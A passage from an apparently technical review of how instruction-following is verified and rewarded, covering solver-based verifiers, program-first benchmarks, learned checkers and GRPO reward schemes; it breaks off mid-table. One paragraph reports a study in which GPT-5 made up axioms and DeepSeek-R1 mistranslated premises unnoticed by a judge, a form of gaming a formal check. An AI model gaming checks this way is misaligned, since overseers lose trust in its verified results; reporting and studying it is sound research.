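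Interactions between checkers stay hidden for a similar reason. If a program treats list markers as numbers, the solver receives a wrong verdict and cannot detect the error. NSVIF tries to prevent such mistakes earlier by showing the model the whole formula when it writes each checker and telling it to consider how constraints affect one another. This could help, but VIFBench is a poor test of it because its instructions are unusually explicit.

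Su and colleagues acknowledge that NSVIF doesn't handle instructions that no output can satisfy. If an agent keeps revising its output until NSVIF accepts it, an instruction of this kind could cause endless retries. NSVIF also makes no distinction between hard constraints, which an output must satisfy, and soft ones, which are only preferences. (This is a different use of "hard" and "soft" from the one in *VERIF*, where the words distinguish code-checkable from semantic constraints.)

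To address this, they propose constraint optimization, in which the solver searches for the best result instead of returning a simple yes or no. The previous section gave one example, using weights to rank instructions by role. Choosing the weights automatically is still an unsolved problem. Someone might ask for an answer "ideally under 100 words", but they are unlikely to specify how much to penalize a 120-word answer.

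Other verifiers also have trouble expressing priority between rules in a formula. *VeryTrace* (2026), which checks a model's reasoning steps, joins its executable constraints with And. It gives the other constraints to a language model, including rules such as "rule 5 takes precedence over rule 1".

### Putting more of the content into the formula

A formula can contain values as well as verdicts. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to check the actions of agents. In its main example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on a budget of $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the arrival day. The agent books a flight that arrives on March 16 and a hotel from March 15. The system extracts the costs and dates from the agent's records and puts them into this formula:

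(total cost ≤ budget) ∧ (flight → check-in date ≥ arrival date)

The total is $750, so the first part is true. The second is false because the check-in date is a day before the arrival date. In NSVIF, a generated checker would compare the dates, and the formula would contain only the result.

Putting the comparison in the formula makes mistakes easier to see. Here, the second comparison should be = instead of ≥, because the user wanted the hotel booking to start on the arrival day and the formula also accepts any later date. A hotel booked from March 20 would pass, leaving the traveler without a room for four nights.

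Zhou, Sheng and colleagues say their method provides mathematical guarantees instead of probabilistic scores. The guarantee covers only the step from the extracted values to the verdict, not whether the values are right or whether the formula captures what the user meant. They report an average improvement of 16.6% over language-model judges. However, the answers counted as correct in this test came from a majority vote among three models, and one of them, Claude 4.5 Opus, was also the judge model in the main comparison. The result shows better agreement with a panel of models, not necessarily with people.

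When some of the truth values are still open, a solver can search for values that satisfy the formula. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) describes Logitext, which can produce a text to fit a formula. The solver, Z3, finds a combination of true and false clauses that satisfies the formula. A language model writes a text to match the combination, checks it clause by clause, and revises it. If several rounds fail, Z3 excludes that combination and finds another. When none are left, Logitext reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable.

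This can reveal a contradiction that nobody has written into the formula. For the email that must have five sentences and also at least ten, Z3 would set both constraints to true, the model would fail to write such an email, and there would be no other combination to try. However, a series of failed attempts doesn't prove that the constraints contradict each other.

The same approach could produce test cases for the instruction about sport. Its four variables have 16 possible combinations, and four of these satisfy the formula:

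- a short text about sport, with or without a table
- a text about something else with a table, either short or long

All four combinations end with a question, and a correct verifier would accept an output that matches any of them. If the published solver prompt is taken literally, NSVIF would accept only the short sports text that includes a table. The solver should list the combinations. Oh and colleagues found that, on content policies with 6 to 21 clauses, GPT-5 alone missed more than 99% of the valid combinations that Z3 could list.

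Logitext can also classify a given text, with mixed results. In an expanded test, it beat the baselines on seven of ten legal and general tasks. Most of its failures came from misjudging individual clauses, though such errors don't always change the final verdict. For example, if the judge wrongly decides that a short football text isn't about sport, the verdict changes only if the text has no table.

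Some instructions don't fit into a fixed formula. Suppose a support chatbot must transfer a customer to a person once they have raised the same unresolved problem three times. A verifier has to find the relevant messages, compare each with the earlier ones and count the repeats. Mazza and Levi (2026) argue in *SCOPE* that checklists and encodings for SMT solvers can't express such steps, because the questions to ask depend on earlier answers or on passages found during the check. In their system, small language models therefore answer only narrow questions about meaning, other functions extract passages and count, and ordinary Python code, which can include loops and conditions, combines the results.

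SCOPE also looks for mistakes in the combination. One model reads the policy and the current program and writes cases on which they probably disagree, including cases where two clauses interact. Another does the same for individual questions. A strong teacher model then labels each case by applying the full policy, without seeing the label intended by the model that wrote it. SCOPE uses a case only if the two labels agree, and then revises the program.

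With GPT-5.4-nano answering the questions, SCOPE was 78% to 87% accurate on four tasks, compared with 38% to 60% when the same model judged the whole policy at once. Leaving out the generated cases lowered accuracy by about four to six points on three tasks and made no difference on the fourth, which was about repeated complaints.

This is better evidence about composition than VIFBench provides, because the policies contain conditions, exceptions and counts. But SCOPE needs human-labelled examples and up to eight rounds of revision for each policy. That effort is reasonable for a company's permanent rules, but not for a single request to a chatbot. Mazza and Levi also note that the program's correctness depends on how the teacher interprets the policy.

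### Errors in the translation

A model could easily mistranslate the instruction about sport as

(S → W) ∧ T ∧ Q

This formula leaves out the "otherwise" condition, so it always requires a table. It is still syntactically valid, and Z3 will process it without an error. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a method for logical reasoning problems, therefore measures separately how often translations run and how often the ones that run lead to the right answer.

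In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a system to translate technical requirements into linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events. 86% of its formulas were satisfiable, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference translation. The 28% is weak evidence about chatbot instructions, because the requirements come from fields such as aerospace and robotics, and an ambiguous sentence may have more than one reasonable translation. Still, the results show that a formula can pass a solver's satisfiability test without capturing what the requirement means.

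In NSVIF's results, only one of the 41 errors came from extracting the wrong constraints, but the instructions were lists with explicit labels, which leave little room for mistakes. Constraints are harder to extract from natural sentences. Oh and colleagues found that some of Logitext's errors came from encoding lists such as "x, y, and z" as joint requirements when they were meant as examples. A request for "a lively opening, with a joke, a quotation or a surprising fact" could go wrong in a similar way if the formula required all three.

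A translation can also add something that isn't in the text. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that translation was the main weak point of systems that combine language models with solvers, and that the models' translations could contain unsupported assumptions. NSVIF prompts the model to use only explicitly stated constraints. This makes the model less likely to invent constraints, but it could also exclude ones that every reader would take for granted.

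A model might also adjust the translation to get a particular result. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested this on logic problems and found it rare when the model wrote the translation and the proof together. When the two steps were separate, GPT-5 sometimes made up axioms while writing the proof, and DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in ways that a language-model judge didn't detect. NSVIF shows the model the output before the model writes the formula, supposedly to help it plan. This could lead the model to write a formula that fits the output. Translating the instruction before the model sees any output would avoid this problem and let the same formula check many outputs.

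A translation that will be reused is also worth checking carefully. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, described in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, translate a company's policy into a formal model and compare a chatbot's answers with it. The paper reports soundness above 99%, meaning the system very rarely approves an invalid answer. A verifier with high soundness may still reject many valid answers, because it can achieve high soundness by approving very little.

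*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a check that needs no reference translation. A model translates a rule into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and then translates that English into a second formula. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the method tries to identify the faulty step and repair it. On two sections of Texas law, rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed.

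The test can miss a mistake in the first step. The wrong formula above would become, in English, "If the text is about sport, stay under 100 words. Always include a table and end with a question." This describes the formula correctly, so the second formula would probably be the same as the first. Comparing the English version with the original instruction would catch the error, much as AutoIF compares a checker's description with the constraint it came from.

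Checking the final verdicts may not be enough either. The wrong formula gives the right verdict in 15 of the 16 combinations of S, W, T and Q. It fails only for a short text about sport that ends with a question and has no table. A test set without such a text would not distinguish the two formulas. *LeanGuard* (2026), a method for checking agents' tool calls, cites work on a model trained to find wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

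A solver can find the missing case if it has two candidate translations. If Z3 were asked for values on which the two formulas above disagree, it would return the only such combination. A program could turn that combination into a question for the user, such as "Should a short text about sport pass without a table?" The user could answer without reading any logic, and the answer would show which formula is right.

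## Starting from a program, or learning a set of checkers

NSVIF, the verifier by Su and colleagues, uses a model to translate an instruction from ordinary language into a formula. Researchers building a benchmark or training set can instead write the formula or program first, to serve as the checker, and then derive the instruction from it. A third approach skips translation and searches for a set of checkers whose results match the labels on existing outputs.

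### From a grammar to an instruction

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COLLIE*, defined a small grammar for constraints on a text, which they call ξ. Its levels are characters, words, sentences, paragraphs and passages, and it has two basic kinds of constraint:

- A count limits how often something occurs. For example, count(ξ, word, "happy") ≤ 3 allows the word "happy" at most three times, and count(ξ, char, sentence) = 50 requires every sentence to have exactly 50 characters.
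- A position fixes what stands at a certain place. For example, pos(ξ, word, 3) = "happy" makes "happy" the third word. Negative numbers count from the end.

Positions can nest, so pos(pos(ξ, paragraph, 3), sentence, −1) is the last sentence of the third paragraph. This states a constraint's scope exactly. "And" (∧) and "or" (∨) join the basic constraints into a larger one, such as

count(ξ, sentence, paragraph) = 2
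∧ pos(pos(ξ, sentence, 1), word, −1) = "math"
∧ pos(pos(ξ, sentence, 2), word, −1) = "rock"

The instruction that matches the formula is "Generate a paragraph with 2 sentences that end in 'math' and 'rock' respectively." A program uses fixed rules to write such instructions, and a parser checks whether each answer satisfies the formula.

The words "math" and "rock" come from real text. The researchers specify only the structure, here two sentences, each with a required last word to be filled in later. A program then searches Wikipedia, news articles and old books for a paragraph that fits. If it finds "He was always good at math. His brother preferred rock," it copies the two last words into the formula, so that paragraph is a known solution. Values chosen without a source text can make a task impossible, like a two-word sentence that begins with "The", or absurd, like a sentence of 1,928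 words.

A known solution to a set of constraints proves that they don't contradict each other, whereas a list of forbidden pairs can miss some contradictions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses such a list, with 13 incompatible pairs of constraint types, to build its training prompts. Each prompt combines one to five constraints from 37 types, with randomly chosen numbers and keywords.

This guarantees only that the checker accepts at least one text, which is slightly weaker than guaranteeing that the instruction, as a person reads it, has a solution. For example, if the sentence splitter wrongly breaks after "Dr.", it will take the wrong values from the source text and make the same mistake when it checks an answer, so the source text will still pass.

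COLLIE's dataset has 2,080 instances of 13 structures. In July 2023, GPT-4 satisfied 50.9% of them. It always began a sentence with the required word, but ended one with the required word only 40% to 60% of the time. The formula can also be used to find which basic constraint failed, so that the model can be given feedback on what to fix. Three rounds of this feedback raised GPT-4's rate to 66%, about the same as it reached with five independent attempts and no feedback. Reasoning models have since nearly solved the benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports 99.0% for GPT-5 and 65.8% for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering.

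Those scores say little about conditions or sequences of tasks, because all 13 structures join their constraints with And. Vasileva also points out that COLLIE uses fixed compositions and doesn't vary the number of constraints. The grammar itself could express some conditions by listing the acceptable cases. "Write one paragraph if you use the word 'error', and otherwise two" would become

(count(ξ, word, "error") > 0 ∧ count(ξ, paragraph, passage) = 1)
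∨ (count(ξ, word, "error") = 0 ∧ count(ξ, paragraph, passage) = 2)

The parser could check this, but the program that writes the instructions would need a new rule, because it produces a phrase for each basic constraint and joins the phrases together.

Fixed rules also produce stilted English, such as the instruction "Please generate a word with exactly 2 character 'v' and exactly 3 character 'i'." Yao and colleagues include an option to polish the wording with a language model, but this brings back the risk of changing the meaning.

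An instruction's wording can differ from its formula even without polishing. In the paper's list of structures, one instruction requires words of "less than six characters", but the formula beside it allows six. A sentence containing "school" would break the instruction and pass the check. The list uses simplified examples, so this error may not affect the dataset, but it is hard to spot because the wording and the formula each look right on their own.

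A formula also checks only the constraints written into it. When asked for a word ending in a certain letter, GPT-4 often made one up. The grammar doesn't require words to exist, so invented words pass. Yao and colleagues had to check for these separately with a dictionary.

More recent work still builds the formal object first. *LIFT* (2026) outlines a document, attaches constraints to its sections, and then writes the prompt. It can also state the same constraints for the whole output, which lets researchers measure the effect of scope while the topic and constraints stay fixed.

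### From a function to an instruction

COLLIE's formulas describe a finished text. *LogicIF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents LogicIFGen, a method that starts instead from a Python function, which describes a procedure. The model being tested has to carry out that procedure from a description in words.

The functions are solutions to programming contest problems and come with test inputs. A language model first replaces the names in the code with neutral ones like `f` and `x`, so that the names don't reveal the algorithm. It also adds one to three state trackers, which are counters that record what happens while the function runs, such as how often a loop runs.

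One of the resulting instructions describes sorting a list from largest to smallest and dropping the numbers one by one into a bag, while keeping a running total. Whenever the total falls below zero, the smallest number comes out of the bag again. A function that does this could look as follows:

```python
def f(n, A):
    val, h, rm, max_sz = 0, [], 0, 0
    for x in sorted(A, reverse=True):
        val += x
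        h.append(x)
        max_sz = max(max_sz, len(h))
        if val < 0:
            y = min(h)
            h.remove(y)
            val -= y
            rm += 1
    return len(h), {"rm": rm, "max_sz": max_sz}
```

For the list 3, −5, 1, the numbers go into the bag in the order 3, 1, −5. The total is then −1, so −5 comes out. This leaves two numbers in the bag, with one removal and a largest size of three. If a model records the bag's size only after removing −5, it still gets two numbers left but reports a largest size of two, so checking the largest size catches a mistake that checking only the final answer would miss.

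To raise the difficulty, a language model rewrites the function with more loops, recursion or function calls. The prompt requires the main result to stay the same, but a changed result would do no harm because the correct answers come from running the rewritten function. The method discards test inputs that crash it.

A model then writes the instruction as if talking a colleague through the task over the phone. In a separate prompt, a model is given both the code and the instruction and judges whether a person could get identical results by following the instruction alone. If the instruction omits something, such as a loop condition or a counter update, the model revises it. Instructions that still fail after three rounds are dropped.

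The benchmark made this way, LogicIFEval, has 426 instructions with 3,050 test inputs. The instructions average 662 words. Zhang and colleagues grade their difficulty with a formula computed from the code:

score = 3 × nesting depth + 2 × function calls + decision points + 0.5 × lines

The tested models are not allowed to write code or use tools. An instruction counts as followed only if the output and every tracker are correct for all of the instruction's test inputs.

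| Model | Hard instructions, output only | Hard instructions, output and trackers | All instructions, output and trackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 74.1% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 73.4% | 51.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.2% | 41.7% | 58.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without reasoning | 44.6% | 24.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 5.0% | 20.7% |

These models all date from August 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Zhang and colleagues think the gap between the first two columns suggests that models sometimes reach the right output without strictly following the steps. Some of the gap could be miscounting, since keeping the trackers is extra work that doesn't affect the output.

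The great advantage of this method is that a single comparison covers branches, loops and order. It has no list of constraints, so it needs no scoring rule that could combine their results wrongly. However, with about seven inputs per function, some branches may never run, and a model could misread those branches without losing credit.

The weak point is again the translation from code into words. Five computer scientists, all co-authors, compared instructions with their functions line by line (the appendix describes a sample of 136) and judged 97% of the instructions complete and correct. If that rate holds for the whole benchmark, about 13 instructions are faulty, and even a model that followed their wording exactly would probably fail most of them.

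An instruction can also describe every line of the code and still mislead. One function combines the entries of a list from last to first, using x for the current position. Positions start at 0, so the function must include the entry at position 0. The instruction opens by describing a loop that "keeps going until x becomes zero", although its numbered steps process each entry before testing x. A model stopped as soon as x reached zero, left out the entry at position 0, and answered 21 instead of 24. The paper classifies this as the model's error, and the numbered steps do support 24, but the opening sentence supports the model's reading.

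A reviewer who can see the code will easily miss such an ambiguity. A stricter test would give only the instruction to another model, have it write a function, and run both functions on the same inputs. This is close to the round-trip test for formulas described earlier, but it needs no solver.

The method also works only for tasks with one computable answer. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave out constraints on style and form. Their benchmark therefore tests whether a model can follow a procedure, but not whether it can write a good reply to a complaint about a late parcel, where thousands of answers are acceptable.

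They also generated 27,324 instructions for training. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, rewarded only when its output and trackers were all correct, gained 16.7 points on a smaller version of the benchmark and 31.4 points on a set of logic puzzles. They credit the trackers for part of these gains, but they compared the trained model only with the original, not with one trained without trackers.

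### Learning checkers from labelled outputs

A company may have thousands of old outputs labeled good or bad but no exact criteria for those labels. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) try to learn checkers from such labels. Their method takes a task description and a set of examples, each with an input, a model's output and a label. In their experiments, the labels come from each benchmark's own evaluator.

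A language model proposes up to three initial sets of Python functions that each return True or False. A function can request fields such as "final answer", which a language model extracts from the output before the code runs. Each set has a rule for combining its functions' results. By default, an output passes only if every function returns True, as with a strict score.

A search then improves the sets over 20 steps. At each step it picks the set with the highest value of

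F1 + α × exploration − β × number of functions + γ × feasibility

The exploration term favors sets that the search has rarely tried to improve. Feasibility is 1 if the set correctly judges more than half of the good outputs and more than half of the bad ones, and 0 otherwise. A language model receives the chosen set with up to ten each of its false acceptances and false rejections, and explains what went wrong. In a second call, the model writes up to three revised sets. The method returns the set with the best F1 score, or the smaller set if two scores are about equal. The final sets contain one to six functions.

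Here are the results for the best of five models on each benchmark. The benchmarks cover mathematics (AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench), tool use (ComplexFuncBench) and instruction following (IFBench).

| Benchmark | Labelled outputs | Initial set | Final set | Final set, another model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 60 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 182 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
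| ComplexFuncBench | 240 | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| IFBench | 300 | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

The paper reports these numbers as F1 scores, but they appear to be macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for good outputs and another for bad ones. Only 34.7% of the labelled IFBench outputs were good, so accepting everything would give a macro-F1 of 25.7 and rejecting everything would give 39.5. GPT-5.4 mini's initial and final sets have exactly these scores, so its reported gain of 13.8 points seems to come from switching from accepting every output to rejecting every output.

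Gemini 3.1 Pro's 81.5 is strong by comparison. If its final set of checkers was equally accurate on good and bad outputs, about 17% of its verdicts were wrong. But the score comes from the same outputs that guided the search, and from the best of 27 settings for α, β and γ. The last column of the table is a better test because it uses new outputs. It still uses the same questions, so none of these results shows how a learned set would handle an unfamiliar instruction.

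### What the learned sets capture

The label describes the whole output, so a set of checkers could in principle learn any composition. The published code shows what the best sets learned.

The IFBench set is essentially one long function with 32 numbered patterns. Each pattern searches the instruction for a fixed phrase, such as "between 50 and 100 words", extracts the numbers and tests the output. An output fails if it breaks any rule that the function recognizes, so the function is a list of separate checkers joined by And. The patterns rely on the benchmark's exact wording, and the one above would miss "50 to 100 words". The search was meant to keep sets small by penalizing each additional function, but it has no penalty for making a function longer.

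The set of checkers also reproduces faults in the official parser that produced the labels. One rule rejects bullet points that begin with bold text because, according to a comment in the code, the parser fails on them. A user who asked for bullet points would be unlikely to object to bold type, but rejecting these answers raises the score because it matches the parser's labels.

Learning from whole outputs can also fix problems caused by interactions between constraints. The initial IFBench function counted a free-standing emoji as a word, which could cause errors in any test of word position or word count. The final version removes emojis first.

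In the other benchmarks, the sets mix real requirements with signs that tend to accompany mistakes. The AIME set compares the final answer with a reference answer, which requires the solution. It also rejects any response that contains the word "try" 12 or more times. A model that is stuck probably writes "let's try" often, but a model that succeeds after many attempts might too.

The ComplexFuncBench set contains simple conditions. For example, when a request mentions a taxi, the record must include a successful taxi search if that tool is available. This resembles a Selection, but the code looks for "taxi", "cab" or "ride" anywhere in the text, even inside other words. A request for a flight with a good cabin would therefore also require a taxi search. The function stores the successful calls without their order, so it can't check whether the agent made them in the right sequence.

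These sets are therefore best seen as predictors of an evaluator's verdict. They predict it mostly by testing the actual constraints on IFBench, but on the other benchmarks they rely partly on correlations, which may disappear when a different model writes the outputs. That could be why the ComplexFuncBench score fell by 22 points.

Prediction can still be useful. When GPT-4.1 could call the learned functions on a draft before answering, its accuracy on IFBench rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. Gains on the other three benchmarks ranged from 1.6 to 6.6 points. But the functions had been fitted to the same questions, so the IFBench result mainly shows that a model does better when it can consult something close to the official checker.

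### Compared with one checker per constraint

| | One checker per constraint | Program first | Learned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | The instruction | A formula or function, with source texts or test inputs | A task and labelled outputs |
| Errors that can go unnoticed | Misread constraints and interactions between checkers | Words that don't match the program | Wrong labels and accidental correlations |
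| Compositions covered | Usually only And | Those written into the program | Those that the labelled outputs can distinguish |

The earlier instruction requires a text about sport to stay under 100 words, any other text to include a table, and every text to end with a question. A model can write separate checkers for length, tables and questions as soon as a user sends this instruction, but those checkers don't specify when each one applies.

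The usual safeguards don't detect when a checker applies a constraint too broadly. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's own model, whose developers had each checker translated back into words, as in AutoIF. Back-translation tests one constraint at a time, so it can't show, for example, that a length limit should apply only to sport.

If the program comes first, the condition is correct by definition, although the instruction derived from it may be worded incorrectly. This approach suits benchmarks and training data, but it doesn't help a user who has already typed an instruction, because no program exists for it yet.

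Learning a set of checkers requires labelled answers to this instruction or to similar ones. If none of these answers is a short text about sport without a table, a set that always requires a table will match the labels as well as the correct set. It is also simpler, so the search may well select it, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

Researchers could use program-first tasks to test the other two approaches. The original program gives the right verdict on any output, so they could hide it, have a model write checkers from the instruction's wording alone, and count the disagreements. The IFBench experiment is fairly close to this, since its labels come from handwritten programs. The five models' initial sets of checkers scored between 25.7 and 41.1, hardly better than rejecting everything. But each set had to cover the whole benchmark at once, which is much harder than writing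 a checker for one known constraint.

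## Generating multi-constraint tasks and training on their checkers

Training on checkers requires thousands of instructions, each with several constraints and a way to check them. FiGV, the method by Liang and colleagues, starts with real requests from a log of chatbot conversations, such as the one about coding skills. A language model proposes suitable constraints for each request, on length, style, content and so on. It then checks that the combined instruction is complete, has no conflicts and gives enough context. This check removed the requirement for ten bullet points from the 50-word answer.

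The same model decides which constraints need code and writes functions for them using AutoIF's cross-testing. For the first round of training, FiGV keeps the best of several answers as an example to imitate, provided its score clears a threshold. The trained model then writes new answers, and FiGV pairs high-scoring ones with low-scoring ones for a second round.

Most other methods follow a similar sequence but replace the last steps with reinforcement learning, in which the verdicts become a reward.

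### Where the constraints come from

Some methods add constraints to a request and then look for conflicts. Pyatkin and colleagues sample up to six constraint types per prompt and check them against a dictionary of conflicting pairs. ImpRIF, by Yang and colleagues, uses a pool of constraints that already have checking code. A model selects a requested number that don't conflict, or the largest compatible subset if that many can't be combined. RAIF, the method in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, applies a fixed validity check to constraints with code. A model then screens whole instructions for seven common problems, such as asking for a very short answer in four sections.

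An added constraint can also conflict with the original request. For example, "Write a paragraph about fashion" already limits the length, so adding "use three paragraphs" contradicts it. A filter that compares only the added constraints would miss this conflict. *Divide-Verify-Refine* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced words like "paragraph" and "sentence" with "text" in its seed requests.

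Other methods work backwards from an existing answer. For VerIF, Peng and colleagues had a model list constraints that an answer already satisfied, and used scripts to add length limits based on its actual length. In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) used nine programs to extract measurable properties from answers. A model proposed semantic constraints, and a filter removed any that the answer didn't meet. The original answer satisfies all the constraints, so a contradiction can arise only if a program or model described that answer wrongly.

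Working backwards from a finished answer produces lists of constraints joined by And. It can't easily recover a Selection, because the answer doesn't show what its writer would have done under a different condition.

### How the methods combine verdicts

FiGV averages the scores for each constraint. If a constraint has checking functions, its score is the mean of their result and a language-model judge's verdict. A 60-word answer can therefore get half credit on a 50-word limit if the judge miscounts.

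VerIF uses one verdict for all the code-checkable constraints and another for all the semantic ones. Both are strict, meaning that a single broken constraint makes the verdict 0. The reward is the average of the two verdicts, so it can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. An answer that breaks one constraint of each kind gets 0, the same as an answer that breaks all of them. Peng and colleagues mention multiplying the verdicts instead, which would give the ordinary strict score over all the constraints, but they trained only with the average.

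RAIF takes composition into account by counting only the constraints that apply, such as those in the correct branch of a Selection. The reward is 2 if an answer satisfies all of these constraints, −2 if it satisfies none, and otherwise the fraction of them it satisfies. With five constraints, satisfying all five instead of four raises the reward by 1.2, while satisfying three instead of two raises it by only 0.2. The largest increase, 2.2, comes from satisfying one constraint instead of none, even if that constraint is trivial.

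| Method | Training data | Composition | Combination of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiGV | 28,000 examples to imitate, 7,000 for comparison | And | average |
| VerIF | 22,000 instructions | And | average of two strict verdicts |
| RAIF | 26,000 tasks, half of them maths problems | And, Chain, Selection | share of constraints that apply, with extra steps for all and none |
| ImpRIF | 8,748 examples to imitate, 11,167 for reinforcement learning | And, with conditions inside single constraints | average, plus bonuses |
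| RECAST | 30,000 examples | And | average |
| Pyatkin and colleagues | mostly 60,000 to 100,000 prompts | And | weighted sum |

ImpRIF's bonuses reward sound reasoning and scoring higher than a stronger model on the same instruction.

### How much the models improved

The table shows scores before and after training. For FiGV and RECAST, the "before" score comes from the same base model trained on the dataset that the method took its seeds from.

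| Method | Model | ComplexBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiGV | GLM-4-9B | not tested | 43.5 → 61.5 |
| VerIF | Tülu 3 SFT, 8B | not tested | 62.0 → 68.6 |
| RAIF | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.5 → 77.4 | 75.0 → 75.3 |
| ImpRIF | Qwen3-8B | 81.4 → 83.3 | 67.9 → 74.9 |
| RECAST | Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | 55.4 → 61.8 |

The papers use different judges and metrics, so scores can be compared reliably only within a row. Gains were often larger for small models. RAIF raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's ComplexBench score from 51.0 to 63.9, but it lowered the score of DeepSeek-Qwen7B, which already reasoned at length, from 66.9 to 62.0.

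RAIF improved Qwen2.5-7B mostly on composed instructions. The model's score rose by 5.2 points on Chain and 3.5 on Selection, compared with 0.7 on And. This is consistent with a benefit from training on composition, but the maths problems also mattered a great deal. With reasoning turned on, the untrained model scored 72.0 on ComplexBench. Training on the composed instructions alone lowered this to 63.9, training on maths alone raised it to 73.8, and training on both raised it to 77.4.

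In ImpRIF, most of the improvement on outside benchmarks came from training models to imitate good answers. Adding reinforcement learning afterward raised ComplexBench scores by only 1.1 to 1.7 points and barely changed FollowBench scores. It helped much more on Yang and colleagues' own test set, where the largest model went from fully satisfying 42.0% of instructions to 57.6%. Reinforcement learning seems to have mainly improved how well the models follow the kinds of constraints that the reward's checkers covered.

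In RECAST, reinforcement learning raised the Llama model's score on FollowBench from 57.1 to 61.8. The gains were less clear on RECAST's own, harder test, where the share of outputs that satisfied every constraint, averaged over four levels of difficulty, rose from 9.1% to 10.9% for Llama and from 9.6% to 10.1% for Qwen. If each level has 200 instructions, as the rounding of the scores suggests, the Qwen gain is four outputs out of 800.

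The most useful ablation of the checks themselves is in FiGV. Liang and colleagues trained GLM-4-9B on answers selected in three ways:

| Check used to select answers | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| One judge verdict on the whole instruction | 66.0 | 56.7 |
| A judge verdict on each constraint | 71.3 | 60.9 |
| The same, with generated functions | 73.9 | 61.5 |

Checking the parts of an instruction separately produced better training data than relying on a judge's overall impression, but this doesn't show that separate checks capture every interaction between the parts.

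Training with more constraints per prompt also seems to help. Pyatkin and colleagues got better results with up to five or six than with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts never have more than three.

### Learning from a group of answers

Most of these methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each instruction, the model writes several answers, often 16, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the others'. The advantage of answer i is

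Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four answers to the request about coding skills, with its original four constraints:

| Constraints met | Strict reward | Advantage | Average reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
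| 4 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.50 | −1.41 |

Strict scoring treats the near misses and the worst answer alike, while average scoring separates them. (Adding up the verdicts, as Pyatkin and colleagues do, gives the same advantages as averaging if every constraint has equal weight, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.)

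If the first answer had also missed a constraint, every strict reward would be 0. Every advantage would then be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

This could happen often with long instructions. The strict scores in Vasileva's benchmark were 5.7% with eight constraints and 1.4% with 12. If every instruction had these success rates, a group of 16 answers would contain at least one fully correct answer about 61% of the time with eight constraints and 20% with 12. The real shares would probably be lower, because successes tend to cluster on the easier instructions.

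Selecting only responses that meet every constraint also favors instructions with few constraints when researchers build training pairs. Pyatkin and colleagues had five models answer prompts with up to five constraints. Of the cases the models got completely right, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five.

### Strict and average rewards compared

Average rewards avoid the empty groups, but *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) calls them ambiguous because one number doesn't show which constraints an answer met.

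*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares two rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that all contain the same two IFBench constraints. One reward gives 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gives 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. In some cases the model learned both constraints faster with the all-or-nothing reward.

For example, suppose that in a group of 16 answers, one meets both constraints, three meet only the first, three meet only the second, and nine meet neither. With partial credit, the fully correct answer has an advantage of +2.45 and each of the six half-correct answers has +0.82, so the half-correct answers' combined advantage is about twice that of the correct one. With the strict reward, the correct answer has an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others has a small negative advantage.

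The result was sometimes reversed when one constraint was much easier than the other at the start. The model could then learn both quickly with partial credit, even when strict training failed. This is probably because the model soon met the easy constraint in every answer. That constraint then added the same amount to every reward, so only the hard one affected the advantages.

So neither reward is always better. The experiment covers only pairs of constraints, and with eight or more, the lack of fully correct answers would probably matter more.

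In *ScopeIF*, Wen, Niu and colleagues give partial credit for near misses, but they warn that averaging this credit can favor the wrong answer. An answer that narrowly misses all three of its constraints might score 0.9 on each and average 0.9, while one that meets two and badly misses the third might score 1, 1 and 0.4 and average 0.8. Their reward therefore ranks answers first by how many constraints they fully meet and uses partial credit only to compare the failures.

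*Replay Failures as Successes* changes the instruction instead. If an answer meets three of four constraints, the method removes the failed one from the instruction and treats the answer as a correct response to the remaining three. This works well for constraints joined by And. It would be riskier for a Chain, where removing a failed first step could leave later steps without the material they need.

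*Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) compares ways to combine the signals that each constraint gives at each token. Summing them gave a better overall score than averaging them or keeping only the strongest. Because these signals come from a teacher model, the result doesn't settle how to combine checkers' verdicts.

### What a contradiction teaches

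Suppose the contradictory request for an email of exactly five and at least ten sentences gets past the filter. The email must also be formal and mention the demo. The model writes four responses:

| Response | Constraints met | Strict advantage | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
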